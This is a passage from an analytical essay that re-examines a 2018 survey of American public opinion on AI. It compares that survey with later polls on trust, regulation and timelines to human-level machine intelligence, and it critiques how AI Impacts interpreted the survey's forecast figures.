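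The nearest recent equivalents are Pew Research Center's questions about confidence in the US government "to regulate use of AI effectively" and in US companies "to develop and use AI responsibly". Pew's *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (2025) reported a widespread lack of confidence in both. Pew asked again in February 2026, when it surveyed 5,119 adults for *Americans and AI 2026*. According to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026), 67 percent distrusted the government on regulation and 59 percent distrusted the companies.

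In 2018, 60 percent of Americans distrusted the federal government to manage AI and 43 percent distrusted tech companies to develop it. Distrust of the government was seven points higher in Pew's later survey, but the change of panel and wording could easily account for that. Pew asks whether regulation will be effective, while Zhang and Dafoe asked only whether institutions would act in the public's interest, and they acknowledged that competence and honesty are separate parts of trust. The 16-point rise in distrust of companies is harder to explain this way. Americans probably still trust tech companies more than the government, but by a smaller margin than in 2018.

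### Demand for regulation

The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI) is an advocacy group that uses polls to campaign for AI regulation. It says its core mission is to demonstrate that the public has valid concerns and wants regulation, and that it aims to "both gauge and shape public opinion". Its *Poll* of 13 December 2023 questioned 1,222 people, and 64 percent said the United States needed rules like the European Union's AI Act, with testing requirements for powerful models. Respondents agreed by two to one that it was the government's role to stop companies going too fast.

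AIPI also announced that the public supported the EU's law "by nearly a 4:1 margin". In the poll, 48 percent were in favour and 13 percent against, so about four in ten took neither side. Respondents answered after reading about the law's tiered approach and testing requirements. AIPI's summary mentions no comparison group that answered without this description, so the poll can't show how much the description affected support.

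The arms-race experiment suggests that a short text may change answers by only a few points. Descriptions could have more influence on opinions about regulation, because many people know little about it. In 2020, Calice and colleagues found that about two-thirds of Americans felt mostly or completely uninformed about the legal and regulatory questions AI raises. Whether a question mentions a downside also matters. Zhang and Dafoe included one in each of their arms-race statements, and about half of respondents agreed. AIPI found 67 percent support for testing all models to make sure they can't be used to create biological weapons, with no downside mentioned, at least in AIPI's summary.

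A university pollster found much the same, however, so AIPI's general finding doesn't depend on its methods. For the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), pollsters asked 1,330 adult citizens in February and March whether the government had done too much, too little or about the right amount to regulate AI. About 65 percent said too little and 8 percent too much. Even among people who expected AI's impact to be very positive, 43 percent said too little.

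Most Americans still want AI controlled, and most still distrust the government to do it. Most now distrust the companies too, whereas opinion of them was about evenly split in 2018. Zhang and Dafoe cited research suggesting that people prefer government regulation when they trust the government more than major companies. Americans in 2026 don't fit this pattern, since they distrust the government at least as much as the companies but still want it to do more. These views are compatible, because people who think the government has done too little have good reason to doubt that it will regulate effectively. Annenberg also found that 52 percent wanted the federal government rather than the states to take the lead, but this preference needn't imply much trust in either.

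Distrust of the government seems to depend partly on who is president. In early 2020, during Donald Trump's first term, 68 percent of Republicans and 27 percent of Democrats at least somewhat trusted the White House to keep society's interests in mind as AI developed. Trump is now in office again, and Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that Democrats have become more doubtful than Republicans about the government's ability to regulate AI. Support for more regulation is less partisan. In Annenberg's survey, 77 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans said the government had done too little.

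## The forecast of human-level AI and its use by AI Impacts

Zhang and Dafoe reported that the median American in 2018 put the chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2028 at 54 percent. AI researchers thought it was decades further off. The research group AI Impacts has used the forecast as evidence of what the public expects from AI, but it has also warned against taking such forecasts at face value. The 54 percent figure depends partly on how Zhang and Dafoe handled missing answers.

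### Where 54 percent comes from

Zhang and Dafoe told respondents that machines must beat the median human at almost all economically relevant tasks to count as high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). These tasks included asking the subtle common-sense questions that a travel agent would ask, but excluded those that law or custom reserves for people, such as jury service. Respondents then estimated the chance that HLMI would exist in 10, 20 and 50 years. The published medians were 54, 70 and 88 percent.

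Every answer fell into one of seven bands, and Zhang and Dafoe coded each band as its midpoint. The table gives the weighted percentage of respondents in each band.

| Chance that HLMI exists | Coded as | In 10 years | In 20 years | In 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 5% | 2.5% | 4.5 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 5–20% | 12.5% | 8.2 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 20–40% | 30% | 14.8 | 6.3 | 2.8 |
| 40–60% | 50% | 20.3 | 16.8 | 10.1 |
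| 60–80% | 70% | 21.1 | 18.2 | 12.3 |
| 80–95% | 87.5% | 10.7 | 22.3 | 14.4 |
| More than 95% | 97.5% | 7.4 | 17.9 | 40.9 |
| Don't know or skipped | average of the rest | 13.0 | 14.3 | 15.6 |

The ten-year median of 54 percent comes from people who gave no forecast. No answer band has that value, but Zhang and Dafoe assigned the average among people who answered, 54.1 percent, to the 13 percent who did not. When everyone is ordered from lowest forecast to highest, the four lowest bands contain 47.8 percent of people. The non-respondents come next and bring the total to 60.8 percent, which takes it past the midpoint.

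Among those who answered, the median is the 40–60 percent band, labeled "equally likely as unlikely". So 54 percent is a correct average, but it doesn't describe the median respondent. The missing answers hardly affect the other two medians.

Excluding missing answers, the three medians are 50, 70 and 87.5 percent, which correspond to the middle band and the next two above it. Someone with no real view might well answer this way, starting in the middle of the scale and moving up a band each time the period got longer. The data can't show how many people did this, but Zhang and Dafoe suspected that respondents had clustered around the middle when rating global risks.

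The 195 respondents with a computer science or engineering degree gave slightly lower probabilities for 2028 than everyone else, with an average of 48 percent against 55 percent. The gap was wider for 2068, with averages of 69 and 81 percent.

### The comparison with AI researchers

Zhang and Dafoe compared these answers with those from a 2016 survey of AI researchers, which Katja Grace published in 2018 with co-authors including Zhang and Dafoe. Grace also co-founded AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI and has run several surveys of researchers.

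The online version of the chapter on forecasts, GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, explains the method (GovAI is the Center for the Governance of AI). Each person had given three points: a probability for 10, 20 and 50 years. Zhang and Dafoe fitted a curve from the gamma family to each person's points. Such a curve, F(t), gives the probability that HLMI exists within t years, and two numbers, a shape and a scale, fix its form. The fitting procedure picks the two numbers that minimise the squared misses:

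(p₁₀ − F(10))² + (p₂₀ − F(20))² + (p₅₀ − F(50))²

For example, if someone answered 50, 70 and 97.5 percent, a gamma curve with shape 1 and scale 14.4 years fits closely, giving 50, 75 and 97 percent. Averaging everyone's curves year by year produces the aggregate forecast, which reached 50 percent in 2026 for the public and in 2061 for the researchers.

The 2026 date adds little to the 54 percent figure. The aggregate curve is an average, and the average answer for 2028 was 54 percent, so the curve had to cross 50 percent at about that time. The date marks when the averaged probability passed one half, and doesn't mean that the public expected HLMI in 2026 specifically. A gamma curve also always approaches 100 percent, so the method treats even people who gave HLMI less than a 5 percent chance in 50 years as expecting it some day.

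In GovAI's summary, the researchers' definition required machines to be better than all humans at all tasks, while the public's required them only to beat the median human at almost all tasks. Zhang and Dafoe doubted that this difference explained the 35-year gap, partly because the gap seemed too large, which is a judgement rather than a test.

Their second reason was a pilot survey on the crowdworking site Mechanical Turk in July 2017, which they say used the researchers' definition and still produced early forecasts. The median forecasts were a 44 percent chance by 2027, 62 percent by 2037 and 83 percent by 2067. But the definition they quote from the pilot describes systems with "the intelligence of an average human being". That is close to the public's definition in 2018 and far from the researchers', so the pilot can't show that the stricter definition would have made no difference.

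A study by Toby Walsh, which they also cite, is better evidence for their view. Within that single study, the median AI expert gave a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by 2061, while the median reader of a news article about AI gave 2039, 22 years earlier. But an earlier expert survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom put the 50 percent point between 2040 and 2050, so experts' dates also vary considerably between surveys. Definitions probably explain part of the 35-year gap, but non-experts seem to have expected human-level AI sooner.

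### Later forecasts by the public

Since 2018, polls with direct questions about human-level AI have found even shorter timelines. In July 2023 the advocacy group AIPI asked 1,001 voters about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a common name for AI with roughly human breadth of ability. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a catalogue of polls that it updated until January 2024, reports that 54 percent expected AGI within five years and 24 percent expected it later. The first figure matches Zhang and Dafoe's 54 percent only by coincidence, since theirs is a probability rather than a share of people.

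In 2023 the Sentience Institute, which studies attitudes to AI and other non-human minds, asked respondents when AGI, "human-level AI" and "superintelligence" would arrive, without defining the terms. The median forecasts were two, five and five years. Many respondents were probably reacting to the names, since it seems unlikely that AI would match humans and far surpass them at the same time. The two years forecast for AGI have passed, but nobody can judge whether the forecast was right, because respondents never said what they meant by AGI.

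The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, did supply definitions in its survey of 2,000 adults, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert-Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). The survey found that 49 percent expected "expert-level AI" within two years and 49 percent expected "superhuman AI" within five. The Institute calls the first figure a majority, though it is just under half.

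The descriptions may have encouraged respondents to give early dates. Bryson Gillette, the pollster, reports in *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) that respondents read that several named companies were working on expert-level AI, and that many researchers thought superhuman AI could follow within months or even weeks. Respondents could answer "already exists", one of five time periods, "never" or "not sure". Three of the five periods ended within ten years.

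Answers to questions about particular tasks are very different. In April 2026 YouGov asked how AI would compare with professionals at 22 tasks a decade later. There was no task at which a majority expected AI to be better. Translation came closest, with 45 percent, followed by weather prediction with 40 percent and creating software with 37 percent. Only 22 percent expected AI to drive better than professional drivers, and 21 percent expected it to perform surgery better than surgeons. A majority expected AI to be either better or "about equal" at only five tasks.

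Professionals are a higher standard than the median human, but these answers are still hard to reconcile with a 70 percent chance of HLMI by 2038. People also expected little progress. About 47 percent thought AI already translated better than professionals, slightly more than the share who expected it to do so in ten years.

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, put the same questions to the public, experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the public expected the slowest progress of the three groups. One question asked when AI would succeed 80 percent of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts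 and 2037 among the public.

The public also expected AI to matter less than experts did. On a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, the public's average forecast for AI in 2040 was 7.25 and the experts' was 8.06. So Zhang and Dafoe's finding that the public expects more of AI than experts do, and sooner, doesn't hold for every way of asking the question.

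### How AI Impacts read the survey

In its catalogue, AI Impacts lists 45 polls it considers high-quality and names Zhang and Dafoe's as one of the most relevant to AI's future capabilities and outcomes. Zach Stein-Perlman, who compiled the catalogue, marked this part of the page as "quite out of date" in later versions. It is still worth checking because the data don't fully support two of its interpretations.

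The first claim is that "most think probably high-level machine intelligence in 10 years". For 2028, only 39 percent of all respondents, or 45 percent of those who answered, chose a probability band above 60 percent. The claim is true of the 20-year question, on which 58 percent of all respondents chose such a band. The mistake could have come from the median of 54 percent. A median of 54 normally means that at least half the sample gave a figure above 50, but this one came from people who gave no figure.

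Seventy-seven percent of respondents called value alignment (making AI act in line with human values) very or somewhat important, although AI Impacts's second reading is that the public does not see it as a priority. Its average rating of 2.55 out of 3 was almost the same as the 2.56 for surveillance, and it ranked sixth of the 13 problems on importance. When Zhang and Dafoe multiplied importance by the likelihood of affecting people around the world, it ranked fifth, just behind the four problems they highlighted. AI Impacts also says that the public does not see critical systems failure as a priority. That claim has more support because the problem came last, but 74 percent still rated it important.

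AI Impacts also used the survey, with better justification, as evidence of public concern. In *The public supports regulating AI for safety*, Stein-Perlman (2023) cited it to show that people worried about privacy, surveillance and cyber attacks, which the survey's ratings do support. He concluded that getting people to care was no longer the main obstacle to a good government response.

The catalogue also compares the forecast with a 2018 Brookings Institution poll, which it says produced "much longer timelines". Brookings asked 2,021 people how likely robots were to take over most human activities within 30 years. Nineteen percent said very likely, 33 percent somewhat likely and 23 percent not very likely, while 25 percent were unsure. Of those with an opinion, 69 percent thought it very or somewhat likely. In Zhang and Dafoe's survey, 68 percent of those with an opinion put the chance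 of HLMI within 20 years above 60 percent, and another 20 percent chose the middle band, which Brookings did not offer. Brookings's respondents seem to have expected a longer wait, but "much longer" is too strong. The questions also differ, because robots taking over an activity is a bigger step than machines being able to do it.

AI Impacts' most useful observation is that people forecast transformative AI without treating it as urgent. Respondents gave HLMI about an even chance of arriving within a decade, but in the same survey AI ranked near the bottom of 15 global risks. Zhang and Dafoe's explanation is that people expected the worst effects only after ten years. This is possible, but it would mean people expected machines to outperform humans at nearly everything and then cause relatively little disruption for a few years.

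AI Impacts' explanation was that some respondents predict human-level AI when a question prompts them to think about it, but don't apply the idea to other questions. The answers about jobs fit this explanation better. The share who disagreed that automation and AI would create more jobs than they eliminate was 53 percent for the next 10 years and 54 percent for the next 50. Yet the average probability respondents gave to HLMI rose from 54 percent within 10 years to 80 percent within 50. If people had taken their forecasts into account, their views on jobs would probably have changed too.

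By September 2023 AI Impacts had become more sceptical. Its *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) calls poll results on extinction risk and the time to human-level AI "striking but misleading". That year's polls implied about five years to human-level AI. AI Impacts thought it implausible that people believed this, because most did not expect AI to take their own job soon and few mentioned transformative AI in answers to open-ended questions. It also noted that framing affected the results. One poll found a median 1 percent chance of extinction from AI over the next century, and another found 15 percent by 2100. The first offered six answers, of which 1 percent was the third-lowest, so people may again have chosen an answer by its position on the scale rather than its value.

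### The forecast in December 2026

The public's forecast runs until June 2028, so it is too early to judge. AI has advanced very quickly at some of the work covered by the definition. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures how long a software task a model can complete at a given success rate, based on the time a human expert would need. When the Forecasting Research Institute began its survey on 20 April 2026, the best model could complete 1.5-hour tasks 80 percent of the time. On 8 May METR added results for a preview of Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, which could complete tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes at the same success rate.

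The forecasters of spring 2026 may already have been too cautious. The median expert forecast for the end of 2026 was only 3.4 hours. At a hypothetical rate of doubling every four months, the figure would have passed eight hours around October 2026, years before the experts' median date and more than a decade before the public's.

But HLMI as Zhang and Dafoe defined it does not exist yet. A system that completes a task 80 percent of the time doesn't necessarily do it better than the median human, and software is only one kind of work. The definition excludes jury service but includes nursing, cooking, cleaning and building, and machines can't yet do most of that physical work as well as an ordinary worker. If the definition is read literally, physical work is the main reason to doubt that HLMI will arrive by mid-2028. For work done at a computer, the public's even odds look far more reasonable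 than they did in 2018.

Experts' forecasts have moved closer to the public's. In a 2023 survey cited by the Sentience Institute, 2,778 AI researchers gave, in aggregate, a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. That was 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey, according to PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*. The researchers' date had barely changed between 2016 and 2022, so nearly all of the shift came in the year after ChatGPT's release.

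Some more recent forecasts are no earlier than 2047. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median of 2050 for AGI, and superforecasters gave 2047. Those dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which both groups gave an 80 percent chance. They also use a different standard, under which AI must outperform a professional who is better than 90 percent of their peers, at no more than five times the cost, but only in non-physical occupations. People closer to the industry have tended to expect AGI sooner. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers advice group 80,000 Hours, put AI company leaders' view in January 2025 at a 25 percent chance of AGI by 2026, but noted that their definition was unclear. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026), which tracks individual forecasters, shows that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved their dates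 later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026.

One way to compare the public with the researchers is to square the difference between each forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if HLMI exists and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave a 10 percent chance of HLMI by 2027. Their figure for 2028 would be slightly higher, but 10 percent is close enough for an illustration.

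| Outcome in 2028 | Public's score (54%) | Researchers' score (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI exists | 0.21 | 0.81 |
| HLMI does not exist | 0.29 | 0.01 |

The two forecasts have the same expected score if the true chance of HLMI by 2028 is 32 percent, halfway between them. Anyone who thinks the chance is lower should expect the researchers' forecast to score better, although the researchers had the advantage of answering five years after the public.

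The table assumes a single definition of HLMI, but machines could meet the public's standard by 2028 and still fall short of the researchers' stricter one. The two groups would then have forecast different events, and the public would score 0.21 and the researchers 0.01. The researchers would come out ahead even though HLMI, as the public understood it, had arrived. A forecast of 50 percent always scores 0.25, and the public's forecast will score close to that whether or not HLMI arrives.
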